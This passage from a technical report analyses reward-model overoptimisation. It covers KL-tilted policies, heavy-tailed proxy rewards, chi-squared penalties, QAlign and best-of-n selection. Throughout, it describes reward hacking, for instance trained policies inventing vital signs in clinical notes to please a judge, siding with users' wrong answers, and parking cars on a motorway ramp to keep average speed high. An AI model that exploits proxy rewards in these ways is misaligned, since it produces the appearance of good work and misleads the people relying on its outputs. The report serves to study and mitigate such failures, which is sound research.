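As β decreases, gold reward rises almost exactly as the Gaussian formula predicts until β is close to 0.5, then falls almost to zero by β = 0.333. The proxy reward keeps improving over the same range. The two weights are equal at β = 0.426, a point set by the same balance between depth and volume that determines whether a hole dominates a simulation.

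Ordinary tests of the reward model would not reveal this. The correlation between gold and proxy reward under the reference policy is 0.99999995, and a sample of a million reference responses has only a 0.1% chance of including the bad one. The divergence is a better warning sign because it jumps from 3 to 16 nats as β falls from 0.5 to 0.4. The proxy reward also rises faster than the Gaussian formula allows. At 20.5 nats, ordinary responses alone would give a proxy gain of √(2 · 20.5), or 6.4, but the actual gain is 9.9.

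The change resembles a first-order phase transition, such as the freezing of water. Ice and water have equal free energies at 0 °C, and at other temperatures the phase with the lower free energy is the stable one. At the transition, the energy jumps by a fixed amount, the latent heat. Here the ordinary responses form one phase and the bad response forms the other. At the crossover, the proxy reward jumps from an average of 2.3 for the ordinary responses to 10 for the bad response, and this jump corresponds to the latent heat.

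In a real transition, the system is so large that the switch is practically instantaneous. In this example the switch is more gradual, and the bad response's share passes 10% at β = 0.48 and 90% at β = 0.38. The switch becomes sharper if rewards and log probabilities grow in proportion, as they might for longer responses. If the proxy rewards of ordinary responses have a variance of 10, and the bad response has a proxy reward of 100 and a reference probability of 10⁻⁹⁰, the crossover stays at β = 0.426, but the share rises from 10% to 90% between β = 0.431 and β = 0.421.

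The same arithmetic shows how far to trust the Gaussian form. The two weights are equal at a second point, β = 0.057, below which the ordinary responses win again and gold reward recovers. But this recovery relies on ordinary responses that score nearly 18 standard deviations above average, and the chance of drawing one is below 10⁻⁶⁸. No measurement could establish that a reward distribution is Gaussian so far out. A fit to typical responses supports the formula only for moderate values of 1/β. (Errors with heavy tails break it in a different way.)

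Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, analyse a similar case with one good output and a group of bad outputs, which the reference policy produces with total probability ε. The proxy scores the bad outputs γ higher than the good one. Their β is the inverse of the coefficient used here. In this report's notation, the bad outputs together become as likely as the good one when β falls to 0.22, for ε = 1% and γ = 1. As before, this value is the difference in reward divided by the difference in log probability. The proxy's mean squared error under the reference policy is proportional to ε, so the proxy looks accurate when ε is small.

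They then computed the tilted distribution exactly for a real language model, the open-weight Qwen3.8-27B. The model answered trivia questions after the user said they believed a wrong answer. It could give only the correct answer or the user's, so they could read both probabilities from the model and didn't need to train it. A second copy of the model acted as a judge that rewarded agreement with the user. The untilted model chose the wrong answer 3.1% of the time. At a β of 0.25 in this report's notation, the tilted distribution chose it 37.7% of the time.

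Correcting the judge with samples from the untilted model helped little. After 256 correct labels, the error was still above 33%, because 97% of the samples were right answers that the judge did not overrate. Labelling samples from a distribution that favours responses an optimised policy might produce reduced the error to 2.1%.

A similar difference appeared after actual training, on a task where a smaller model wrote clinical notes from doctor-patient conversations. The judge gave higher scores to notes that recorded vital signs, including invented ones. Dandapanthula and colleagues had another model rewrite the judge's instructions using eight labelled notes, then trained against the revised judge. Notes with three or more invented vital signs made up 1.6% of the original model's output. Training raised that share to 19.8% when the eight notes were typical ones, but lowered it to 1.0%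 when they came from the distribution that gives more weight to likely exploits. This test used a language model in place of the physicians as the reference evaluator.

### The total gain and the total loss

The covariance formula gives the effect of a small step in 1/β. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, a paper from Apple, derive exact expressions for the whole distance from the reference policy to the tilted distribution. Their first theorem concerns the reward that training optimises:

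reward gain = β · [ KL(π*, π_ref) + KL(π_ref, π*) ]

The sum in brackets is the Jeffreys divergence, which treats the two distributions symmetrically. The proof takes two lines. Because log(π*/π_ref) equals r/β − log Z, averaging it over the tilted distribution gives

KL(π*, π_ref) = ⟨r⟩_tilted / β − log Z

and averaging its negative over the reference policy gives

KL(π_ref, π*) = log Z − ⟨r⟩_ref / β

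Adding the two divergences cancels log Z. In the three-response example at β = 0.25, the divergences are 2.68 and 2.60 nats. Multiplying their sum by β gives 1.32, which matches the rise in average proxy reward from 0.31 to 1.63.

This disproves the square-root law, as Monteiro Paes and colleagues say, but only as a general law. For Gaussian rewards, both divergences equal σ²/(2β²) and the theorem gives a gain of σ²/β, so the square-root law is exact. For other distributions, the gain can lie above or below the value the law predicts.

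Their second theorem gives the change in any quantity, including gold reward, as a covariance under the reference policy:

gold gain = Cov_ref( g, exp(r/β) ) / ⟨exp(r/β)⟩_ref

This method also uses reweighting, and it lets developers forecast the effect of a given β before training. In tests on summarisation and safe responses, the forecasts of proxy gain usually stabilised with fewer than 1,000 samples per prompt, though small β required more. Best-of-n came close to the forecast limit, but policies trained by reinforcement learning fell well short of it.

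The covariance is exact, but an estimate of it can include only the errors that appear in the sample. In the example with one bad response, the chance that 10,000 reference samples include that response is about 1 in 100,000. So the estimate would almost certainly forecast an average gold reward above 2 at β = 0.333, where the true value is 0.03.

A further result compares a policy tilted by the proxy with one tilted by the gold reward at the same β. Let e be the error, proxy reward minus gold reward. The gold reward lost to the error is

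loss = −Cov_gold( g, exp(e/β) ) / ⟨exp(e/β)⟩_gold

where the subscript means the distribution tilted by the gold reward. Monteiro Paes and colleagues write it as a covariance under the reference policy, which is equivalent. They conclude that the effect of the error grows exponentially as β falls. The three-response example agrees: the loss is 0.02 at β = 1 and 0.62 at β = 0.25.

The exponential appears inside a covariance, however, so a large error does not always cause a large loss. Losses arise when the overrated responses are worse than the responses they displace. Noise that is independent of gold reward causes no loss at a fixed β, as the Gaussian case showed, although it moves the policy further from the reference policy. The loss can also be negative. A proxy that doubles every gold reward has large errors, but it has the same effect as halving β with a perfect reward.

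Monteiro Paes and colleagues also bound the loss by a constant times the root-mean-square error of the proxy under the reference policy. The constant depends on β and can be very large. In the example with one bad response, the root-mean-square error is 0.0003, yet at β = 0.333 the loss is about 3, so the constant would have to be over 9,000. (The theorem requires bounded rewards, but cutting off the Gaussian far from its mean barely changes the example.) A small average error therefore does not guarantee a small loss when β is small.

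They use the bound to explain why averaging reward models helps. With n models, the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, assuming the models' errors are independent and average out to zero. An error that all the models share stays in the average, just as a committee of potentials fails to detect errors its members share.

### Do real models have a critical β?

The term "phase transition" entered the study of reward errors with a different meaning: a sharp fall in true reward as the policy network grows. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) trained policies on nine faulty proxy rewards in simulated traffic, epidemic control, insulin dosing and a video game, and found such a fall for four of the nine rewards. In the traffic simulation, for instance, smaller networks merged cars onto a motorway, but larger ones parked them on the ramp because this kept the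 average speed high. Proxy and true reward had a strong positive correlation in most cases. The experiments used small, specialised policies of an earlier generation and varied network size rather than β.

*Potential emergence in LLM agents* (Song and Zhu, 2026) applies statistical physics to language models more directly. Song and Zhu trained Qwen3.5-9B on two small tasks, choosing the next of 8 safety tests and choosing the next of 12 steps in a physics problem. They treated each test or step as a state and ignored the wording, which let them measure every transition probability from 4,096 samples per state. After each of eight training rounds, they reset the reference policy to the current one. If every round reached its optimum, the rounds would add up to a single tilt with a β of 0.375 divided by the number of rounds.

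The trained models behaved as if β were 3.0 times that value in one task and 3.5 times in the other. With this adjustment, the tilted distribution predicted the changes in transition probabilities with correlations of 0.76 and 0.89. Song and Zhu also tracked an order parameter, which in physics is a measure of how organised a system is. Theirs measures how well a single energy-like value for each state explains the direction of transitions. It increased as β fell, and the theory they fitted to it predicts a smooth curve with no critical point.

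They also tested how β differs from the writing temperature. Lowering the writing temperature from 1 to 0.7 concentrated the model's choices and raised the average reward but did not raise the order parameter. The tasks defined their rewards directly, so the experiment provides no evidence about errors in a proxy.

Wang (2026), in *When Do Gaussian Priors Fail?*, reports critical values of β below which a generative model of molecular shapes loses variety. The model is a diffusion model, which produces its output by removing noise step by step, and it works in a compressed space that another network learns. Wang trained it on the thermal distribution of alanine dipeptide, a small molecule that is a standard test case, then fine-tuned it with a reward for approaching one target shape. The critical value, the smallest β at which the model still covers the molecule's separate shapes, was 0.224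 when the compressed space followed a single Gaussian and 0.00316 when it followed a mixture of Gaussians, a ratio of 71.

At the exact optimum, the ratio would be only 0.69. Nearly all of the difference therefore came from the limited network and training, not from the Boltzmann form of the optimum. Wang distinguishes this collapse from overoptimisation because the collapse can occur with a well-designed reward.

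*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives another reason why a policy might collapse at small β even though the tilted distribution does not. When the reward is 1 or 0, the exact optimum keeps the reference policy's odds between correct answers, but a model may be unable to represent that optimum. At small β, any gain in such a model's share of correct answers outweighs closeness to the reference policy, and memorising a single correct answer is an easy way to get that gain. This prediction is qualitative, and the paper illustrates it on a toy model.

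*Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics* (Samanta, Holtzman and West, 2026) compares the training of language models with crystallisation, using tasks such as picking a random number. The pretrained model is like a liquid because different prompts produce many different distributions of answers. Supervised fine-tuning collapses these distributions onto one of them, much as a crystal grows from a seed. Reinforcement learning then shifts probability among the same few answers. The paper's control variable is the stage of training, so the comparison does not identify a critical β.

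None of these four projects lowered β past the point where a rare, overrated response should dominate. Even an experiment that did so could miss the sudden switch if it recorded only averages across prompts. Each prompt has its own partition function and therefore switches at its own value of β, so many sudden switches would average out to a smooth decline in gold reward.

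## When does no penalty coefficient protect against reward errors?

In the examples so far, a large enough β kept overrated responses rare. If the reward has a heavy upper tail, no value of β achieves this, because the tilted distribution does not exist.

### Light and heavy tails

The upper tail of a reward distribution is the chance P(r > x) of a reward above x, for large x. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, call a distribution heavy-tailed if

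exp(t·x) · P(r > x)

grows without limit as x increases, for every positive t. The chance of an extreme reward then falls more slowly than any exponential. All other distributions are light-tailed. If the chance of a reward above x is x⁻² (for x above 1), one response in 100 scores above 10 and one in 10,000 scores above 100. With a light tail of e⁻ˣ, the figures are one in 22,000 and one in about 3 × 10⁴³.

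The partition function Z is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference policy's responses. With the x⁻² tail and β = 10, responses that score above 100 contribute at least 10⁻⁴ · e¹⁰, or 2.2, to this average. Those above 1,000 contribute at least 3 × 10³⁷, and the contributions keep growing, so Z is infinite. At β = 100, the lower bound is only 0.02 for responses above 1,000, but it is 3 × 10³⁵ for those above 10,000. A stronger penalty only raises the reward at which the contributions become large, and Z is still infinite.

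When Z is infinite, so is the highest possible value of the training objective, β · log Z. No policy is then optimal, because another always scores higher. The borderline case is an exponential tail. If P(r > x) is exp(−x/s), Z is finite for β above s and infinite otherwise. With a Gaussian tail, Z is finite at every β.

### Energies with no lower limit

Chemists know the same problem from some classical potentials. The Buckingham potential, an older hand-built formula, gives two atoms at distance d the energy

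A · exp(−B·d) − C/d⁶

As the atoms approach each other, the repulsion levels off at A while the attraction falls towards minus infinity. The volume within distance d of an atom is proportional to d³, so the share of the volume with an energy below −D shrinks only as D^(−1/2). This tail is heavy, so Z is infinite at every temperature.

Chemists can still use the formula because an energy barrier usually keeps atoms out of this hole at moderate temperatures. In a hot simulation, a pair of atoms can cross the barrier and collapse onto each other. To prevent this, modellers add a repulsion that rises faster than 1/d⁶ as d shrinks, such as one proportional to 1/d¹². The energy then has a lower limit, and Z is finite for a fixed number of atoms in a closed box.

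This remedy changes the energy but not the temperature. It also makes the potential more accurate, because real atoms repel each other strongly at short range. Developers of reward models have no comparable law for predicting the true value of an unusual response.

### High reward at almost no divergence

Kwa and colleagues show how a policy can exploit a heavy tail cheaply. They pick a threshold t and raise the total probability of responses scoring above t to c/t, where c is a constant. On each side of the threshold, the responses keep their relative probabilities. If p is the new probability of scoring above t and q the old one, the divergence from the reference policy is

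KL = p · log(p/q) + (1 − p) · log( (1 − p)/(1 − q) )

With the x⁻² tail, q is t⁻² and the responses above t have an average reward of 2t. Taking c = 10 gives these results:

| Threshold t | Old chance of exceeding t | New chance | Rise in average proxy reward | KL (nats) | Largest possible change in gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | 10% | 20 | 0.60 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.0001% | 1% | 20 | 0.08 | 0.41 |
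| 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹⁰ % | 0.001% | 20 | 0.00015 | 0.017 |

The proxy reward rises by 20 at every threshold, but the KL divergence required falls towards zero as the threshold increases. A rise of 10 requires about half as much divergence, 0.038 nats at the second threshold and 0.00007 at the third. At the highest threshold, even β = 1,000 would impose a penalty of only 0.15 on the gain of 20. If the proxy reward were Gaussian with variance 1, the same gain would require at least 200 nats.

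The last column assumes that gold reward is Gaussian with variance 1 under the reference policy. A policy's average gold reward can then differ from the reference policy's by at most √(2·KL), so a policy with a very small KL divergence from the reference has almost the same average gold reward. Kwa and colleagues call this lack of improvement "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target, even though gold reward need not fall below its starting value.

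Their theorem proves that such policies exist but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think that reward and divergence would more likely both grow without limit under a fixed penalty, which might let gold reward grow as well. They are more pessimistic about training that holds the divergence at a fixed target. In their toy model of this case, making rare exploits more extreme raises a policy's proxy reward more than keeping its ordinary responses good does.

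### Errors that are independent of gold reward

Kwa and colleagues prove the opposite for light-tailed errors. If the proxy reward is the gold reward plus an independent, light-tailed error, and the gold reward is also light-tailed but has no upper limit, then the average gold reward at the optimum grows without limit as β falls.

The reason is that the weight of a response splits into two factors:

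exp(r/β) = exp(gold/β) · exp(error/β)

If the error is independent of gold reward, the second factor has the same average at every level of gold reward, so dividing by Z cancels it. As in the Gaussian case, the optimum therefore favours high gold reward exactly as strongly as with a perfect proxy. This requires the average of the second factor to be finite. With an exponential tail, the average is infinite at small β, so the theorem requires tails that fall faster than every exponential.

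*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) derives a similar division for best-of-n when gold reward has an upper limit. Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, gold reward is 1 for correct answers and 0 for incorrect ones, and the proxy adds independent noise. With Gaussian noise, accuracy approaches 100% as n grows. With Laplace noise, which has exponential tails, accuracy levels off, at 73% if the noise has scale 1. A perfect reward would give the same accuracy at β = 1. With heavy-tailed noise, accuracy eventually returns to 50%, because an extreme score is then almost no evidence of whether the answer is correct.

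This return can be very slow. In simulations with up to 512 responses, Gui and colleagues saw clear declines for noise with very heavy tails but none for the mildest heavy-tailed noise they tried. Noise can therefore meet the definition of heavy-tailed and still do no harm at the values of n that developers use.

Independence is a strong assumption, and it cannot be replaced by the weaker assumption that errors average zero at every level of gold reward. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which gold reward has a standard normal distribution. The proxy has a Gaussian error with variance 4 when gold reward is between −1 and 1, and no error otherwise. The highest proxy scores then come almost entirely from responses with gold reward in that range. They state that as the proxy threshold rises, the average gold reward of responses above it tends to 0. The correct limit is 1, the top of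 the range, but their conclusion still holds because the average no longer grows without limit.

For Gaussian errors, a short formula shows what matters. If responses with gold reward g have errors with variance σ², their average weight is the same as if every one of them had the reward

g + σ²/(2β)

As β falls, the variance term outgrows any fixed difference in gold reward. In the earlier example where wrong answers had the wider spread, right and wrong answers are level under the formula at β = 0.625, where accuracy had fallen back to 50%. Gui and colleagues prove that best-of-n can do worse than random choice when the variance is largest at low gold reward. In one simulated failure, the proxy still ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

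Real reward models show signs of this pattern. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* used six reward models to score 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 combinations of problem and language model. Wrong answers scored lower on average, but their scores often had a larger variance. Kwa and colleagues suspect that this general kind of dependence explains why Gao and colleagues saw gold reward fall, even though reward models appear to have light tails.

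### Measurements of reward-model tails

The evidence for light tails starts with two small reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested in 2024: a model with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling, which has 7 billion. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 short responses from a Llama chat model. The smaller model's scores and Starling's scores on the chat responses were approximately normally distributed. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous because of an outlier.

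Kwa and colleagues also ran an automated search for text with unusually high scores. The best result scored only modestly above ordinary text and was extremely improbable under the language model. Producing it 1% of the time would have added 13 nats of KL divergence from the language model and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. The exploits in the table, by contrast, gain a lot of reward with little divergence. The search covered only a tiny part of the possible text, so it could have missed exploits of that kind.

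More recent measurements also suggest that reward model scores have light tails. In *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*, Li, Qian and Mou (2026) drew 5,000 completions from each of two partial solutions to a competition mathematics problem and scored them with a Skywork-Reward-V2 reward model. The bulk of each score distribution was irregular, but the upper tail closely followed a Gaussian. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe common open reward models as roughly light-tailed on familiar prompts.

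None of these samples can rule out a heavy tail among responses they are likely to miss. If one response in a million came from a heavy-tailed group, a sample of 5,000 responses would have a 0.5% chance of including any from that group, yet Z would be infinite at every β.

Small samples can also make a light tail look heavy. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, estimated the tail index of scores from a toxicity classifier, not a reward model. The index is positive for power-law tails and near zero for exponential or Gaussian ones. A small disturbance to the language model seemed to raise the index by 0.28 with 2,000 prompts, but the difference was 0.009 with 30,000. The estimates, around 0.9 to 1.2, suggested very heavy tails, but the classifier's scores lie between 0 and 1. After Zhou converted them to an unbounded scale, the index fell to between −0.18 and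 0.

The word "heavy" has a second meaning in this literature. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) reports tails from light to heavy across 500 prompts and adapts its selection rule to each prompt's tail. In that paper, a heavy tail means that many responses score close to a fixed maximum reward, and because rewards cannot exceed that maximum, the tail cannot make Z infinite.

Gui and colleagues measure how good the top-scoring responses are, rather than the shape of the tail. They examined 65 combinations of task and reward model, with 32 responses per prompt. In six combinations, all involving writing code, the top-scoring eighth of responses were correct less often than the responses overall. One reward model did best at n = 2 and had lost 6 percentage points of accuracy by n = 32, and three others did harm from the start. This is direct evidence of harmful errors at the top of the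 ranking, but it covers only the highest-scoring few of 32 responses.

### Bounded rewards

Kwa and colleagues accept that no real reward has an infinite tail, since a language model with a limited context can write only finitely many texts, and one of them must have the highest score. Z is then finite at every β, and a crossover replaces the divergence. But they argue that a reward can still behave like a heavy-tailed one over the range that matters.

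Whether the crossover is a problem depends on where it falls. Consider the earlier example of ordinary responses with Gaussian rewards and one bad response, except that the bad response now has a probability of one in a million and gets the highest possible proxy reward.

| Highest possible proxy reward | β at which overrated responses reach half the output | Gold gain of ordinary responses at that β |
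|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.67 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 7.2 | 0.14 |
| 1,000 | 72 | 0.014 |

With a maximum of 1,000, only a β well above 72 keeps the overrated responses rare, and such a β improves the ordinary responses by less than 0.014 standard deviations. An equilibrium exists at every β, but no β keeps the overrated responses rare while improving the ordinary ones by a useful amount.

Developers can lower the maximum by clipping the reward, but this guarantees protection only if β is large enough. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, the optimal policy can multiply the odds between two responses by at most exp(1/β). At β = 0.1, this factor is about 22,000, so a group of responses with a reference probability of one in a million can reach at most 2.2% of the output. At β = 0.05, the same group can reach 99.8%.

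Clipping the reward also discards information. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading agent whose true reward, profit, is itself heavy-tailed. If its developers clip the reward, a large loss and a ruinous one get the same reward, so the agent isn't trained to prefer the smaller loss. For a language model, every response above the clipping point gets the same reward, so among those responses the optimal policy keeps the reference model's odds of producing an excellent one rather than an overrated one.

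Developers have to apply the limit to each response. Kwa and colleagues show that limiting a function of the average reward makes the problem worse when the tail is heavy. Once the average is high enough, further reward barely raises the objective, and the best remaining way to raise it is to reduce the divergence. Nearly optimal policies then have a high proxy reward and no gain in gold reward, as in the last row of the first table.

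### The chi-squared penalty

Another remedy changes the penalty. The chi-squared divergence is

χ² = sum over y of π(y)² / π_ref(y) − 1

Chi-squared divergence averages the ratio π/π_ref over the policy's responses, whereas KL averages its logarithm, so chi-squared penalises large increases in the probability of rare responses far more heavily. All three policies in the first table have a chi-squared divergence of about 100, so moving the threshold further out no longer reduces the penalty for the exploit.

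Replacing KL by χ² in the objective and setting the gain from moving a little probability to zero gives the optimum

π(y) = π_ref(y) · max(0, r(y) − t) / (2β)

with the threshold t chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. The weight grows in proportion to reward instead of exponentially. Zhang and colleagues derive this form as one case of a wider family, the Rényi divergences. It requires the reward to have a finite variance, which an x⁻² tail just fails to have and an x⁻³ tail has. With an x⁻³ tail, the KL-penalised optimum does not exist at any β, but the chi-squared one exists at all of them.

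A standard inequality (Cauchy–Schwarz) provides the guarantee. For any policy,

average error ≤ (root-mean-square error under the reference policy) · √(1 + χ²)

A proxy that is accurate on the reference policy's output therefore stays accurate on a new policy's output, as long as χ² is not too large. Limiting KL does not guarantee this. In the earlier example with one bad response in a billion, the average gold reward peaked at about 1.9 under a KL penalty. With a χ² penalty and a threshold of 3, it reaches 3.5, and only about one in 55,000 outputs is the bad response. The protection still ends if β becomes too small. Once the threshold reaches about 5.4, the bad response is as likely as all the others combined.

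*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) applies this penalty when selecting among a model's responses and proves that no selection method can do much better in the worst case. The unavoidable loss depends on the proxy's mean squared error and on how often the reference policy writes good responses. If 1% of its responses are good and the root-mean-square error is 0.02, no selection method can guarantee a loss below about 0.05. For training on human comparisons, *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) proves a bound on the loss with one term proportional to β and another proportional to 1/β, so developers still have to choose the coefficient well.

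The main drawback of a chi-squared penalty is that it can keep the policy too close to the reference policy. KL divergence never exceeds log(1 + χ²), so a chi-squared divergence of 100 limits KL divergence to 4.6 nats, and a policy 20 nats from the reference has a chi-squared divergence of at least 485 million. In tests on mathematics and multiple-choice questions with up to 1,024 responses per prompt, Hsu and colleagues found that the chi-squared rule resisted overoptimisation but stopped improving early, so it missed gains where the proxy was reliable.

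Zhang and colleagues tested the penalties in actual training, on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Because their proxy had light tails, they made it heavy-tailed by raising each reward to the 6th, 8th or 10th power while keeping its sign. Gold reward rose and then collapsed with a KL penalty, but rose and levelled off with Rényi penalties of order 2 (which equals log(1 + χ²)) to 10. A second experiment, in which the policy exploited weaknesses of an unaltered reward model, gave a similar result. Both comparisons used β = 1 for every penalty, and these Rényi divergences are never smaller than KL, so part of the benefit may come from the penalty's greater strength rather than its different shape.

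## Does sampling at a fixed temperature avoid overoptimisation?

A trained policy depends on both the objective and how it was optimised. Some methods separate the two by keeping the model's weights fixed. They sample responses from the reference policy, score them with the proxy reward and choose among them, so any overoptimisation comes from the rule for choosing.

### A Monte Carlo chain for text

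One such method, QAlign, samples text much as Monte Carlo simulation samples molecules. A Monte Carlo program for molecules moves an atom at random. If the move raises the energy by ΔE, the program accepts it with probability exp(−ΔE/kT). If it rejects the move, it counts the old arrangement again. Basin hopping uses the same acceptance rule but relaxes the structure before applying it.

Faria and Smith (2025), in *Sample, Don't Search*, adapted QAlign from a sampler for machine translation. It starts with one response from the reference policy and then repeats three steps:

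1. Cut the current response at a random token.
2. Have the reference policy write a new ending from that point.
3. Keep the new response with the probability below, and otherwise keep the old one.

min( 1, exp( (r_new − r_old)/β ) · (old length / new length) )

If the new response has the same length and scores one point lower, the chance of keeping it is 37% at β = 1 and 14% at β = 0.5.

To see why this produces the tilted distribution, take two responses, y and y′, that begin with the same words and differ after the cut. Suppose that the chain already follows the tilted distribution. The probability that it is at y, cuts at this point and proposes y′ is

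P(shared beginning) · P(ending of y) · P(ending of y′) · exp(r(y)/β) / ( Z · length of y )

where each P is a probability under the reference policy. The probability of the reverse proposal differs only in the reward and the length. The acceptance rule makes up for exactly this difference, so the chain moves from y to y′ as often as it moves back, and the distribution stays the same. A cut at the first token replaces the whole response, so the chain can reach anything that the reference policy can write. It therefore converges to the tilted distribution from any starting point.

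Z cancels in the acceptance rule, as it does in molecular simulation. The reference probabilities also cancel, because the reference policy generates the proposals. QAlign therefore needs only a reward score and a model that can continue a given text, so it works with models whose weights are private. Each step rewrites half a response on average, so a chain of 1,000 steps generates about half as many tokens as 1,000 separate responses. But the steps have to run one after another, so the chain takes longer to finish.

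### What the experiments compared

Faria and Smith first tested QAlign on school mathematics problems, with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the reference policy and a reward model that they trained for the task. They generated up to 4,096 solutions per problem. Best-of-n improved at first and was ahead of QAlign for a while, but its error rate then began to rise while QAlign's kept falling. On a variant of the test with changed numbers and added irrelevant clauses, the reward model was less reliable, and QAlign only matched a plain majority vote that ignored the reward.

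The second experiment used Tülu 3, an open model family, with a general reward model and 1,024 responses per question. The table gives percentage accuracy on competition mathematics (MATH500), school mathematics (GSM8K), questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), academic knowledge (MMLU-Redux) and following explicit instructions (IFEval).

| Benchmark | Best-of-n | Majority vote | Reward-weighted vote | QAlign | Preference-tuned model, majority vote |
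|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 31.6 | 49.4 | 53.0 | 58.0 | 55.8 |
| GSM8K | 74.3 | 86.3 | 85.2 | 87.8 | 87.9 |
| TruthfulQA | 45.3 | 43.7 | 46.1 | 51.5 | 45.4 |
| MMLU-Redux | 57.1 | 59.4 | 62.2 | 62.5 | 62.7 |
| IFEval | 59.3 | 72.6 | 49.5 | 75.4 | 76.2 |
| Average | 53.5 | 62.3 | 59.2 | 67.1 | 65.6 |

The last column shows results for a version of the same model that its developers had trained on 271,000 preference pairs by direct preference optimisation. QAlign's average lead over this version comes mostly from TruthfulQA, with some from MATH500. The preference-trained model was slightly ahead on the other three benchmarks. Best-of-n began to decline at a smaller budget than in the first experiment, but it still beat a single response, which had an average accuracy of about 43%.

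These results do not isolate the effect of temperature, because QAlign also uses voting. Its final answer is the most common answer in the chain or, for open-ended tasks, the response most similar to the others. Best-of-n returns a single response without voting. Plain majority voting, which uses no reward, beats best-of-n by 8.8 points on average. QAlign adds a further 4.8 points, which is a better measure of the contribution from sampling the tilted distribution than its total lead over best-of-n.

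Voting over many draws also hides an error that has a minority of the probability and makes one that has a majority nearly certain. In the earlier example with three responses, A and B are correct and C is wrong. At β = 1, C has 4.7% of the probability in the tilted distribution, so a single draw is wrong 4.7% of the time and a vote over many draws almost never is. At β = 0.25, C has 64%, and the vote is almost always wrong.

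The reward-weighted vote gives each response from the reference policy a weight of exp(r/β), so it estimates the same vote as QAlign, and the two would agree given the same β and unlimited samples. At 1,024 samples they differed by 7.9 points on average, so if both used the same β, at least one was still far from the result it would reach with unlimited samples.

The strength of selection differed too. Faria and Smith chose β so that the chain accepted about half of its proposals, which gave β = 1 in the first experiment and β = 0.5 in the second. If rewards are Gaussian and each step rewrites the whole response, 50% acceptance corresponds to a β of about 1.05 standard deviations of the reward and a divergence of 0.46 nats, about the same as best-of-3. QAlign usually keeps part of the old response, which makes acceptance easier and allows a smaller β. If old and new rewards had a correlation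 of 0.5, the divergence would be 0.9 nats, between best-of-5 and best-of-6. Best-of-1,024 can reach 5.9 nats, so the experiments probably compared mild selection followed by a vote with very strong selection and no vote.

### The effective temperature of best-of-n

Additional computation does different things in the two methods. More steps bring QAlign closer to one fixed distribution, whereas a larger n changes the distribution that best-of-n samples from. Faria and Smith express this change as a falling temperature. The highest of n Gaussian rewards with mean μ and standard deviation σ is typically near

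μ + σ · [ √(2·log n) − (log log n + log 4π) / (2·√(2·log n)) ]

and tilting moves the mean to μ + σ²/β. Setting the two equal gives

effective β = σ / [ √(2·log n) − (log log n + log 4π) / (2·√(2·log n)) ]

With σ = 1, the effective β is 0.52 for n = 32, 0.32 for n = 1,024 and 0.21 for n = 1,000,000. It approaches zero slowly as n increases.

The formula assumes that n is large, that no two responses have the same reward, and that the rewards follow a mixture of two Gaussians, with the top scores coming from the wider one. In that case, n counts only the draws from the wider group. Faria and Smith saw such two-part distributions in the scores of 1,024 responses to each of nine mathematics problems. If the wider group consists of wrong answers, as it often did in the measurements of six reward models described earlier, a falling effective temperature favours them.

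The two methods match only in typical reward. Under tilting, the spread of rewards stays at σ, while for best-of-1,024 it shrinks to about 0.35σ. The effective β is also proportional to σ, so it varies from prompt to prompt. A fixed β has little effect on prompts where the rewards hardly differ and a large effect where they vary widely, whereas best-of-n applies equally strong selection to every prompt.

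Huang and colleagues attribute the decline of best-of-n to the fact that n sets both the amount of computation and the strength of selection. Their upper bound on the loss of gold reward has one term that shrinks as 1/n, because more draws are more likely to include a good response, and another that grows as √n times the proxy's root-mean-square error. They prove that in some cases the loss grows at about the latter rate. Their method, which uses the chi-squared penalty, sets β separately from n, and its guarantee holds however large n becomes.

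In their tests, the harm depended on the reward model, because drift as n grows does little damage when the top-scoring responses are good. On school mathematics with the small model Phi-3-Mini and 8,192 responses per problem, best-of-n with the smallest reward model was 5.6% less accurate than the reference policy, while their method with a tuned β was 0.9% more accurate. With the largest reward model, best-of-n gained 13.1% and their method 12.4%, a difference within the margin of error.

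### Selection by rank

Best-of-n has a protection that tilting lacks, because it ignores the size of an error. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the exact probability that it returns a response y when all rewards are different:

F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ

Here F(y) is the chance that a response from the reference policy scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) is the chance that it scores strictly lower. Only the order of the rewards matters, so raising the top score from 10 to 10,000 changes nothing. It also follows that no response can become more than n times as likely as it was under the reference policy.

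Beirami and colleagues also show that log n − (n − 1)/n, which many papers had used as the formula for the divergence of best-of-n, is only an upper bound. If a model has just two equally likely responses, for example, the divergence never exceeds log 2 (0.69 nats), while the formula grows without limit as n increases.

The earlier example with one bad response (reference probability 10⁻⁹, proxy reward 10, gold reward 0) shows how much rank selection can help. The table compares best-of-n with tilting at two levels of divergence.

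| Method | KL (nats) | Chance of the bad response | Average gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-43 | 2.8 | 4 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.2 |
| Tilting, β = 0.504 | 2.8 | 5.5% | 1.9 |
| Best-of-10,000,000 | 15.1 | 1% | 5.3 |
| Tilting, β = 0.405 | 15.1 | 71.5% | 0.7 |

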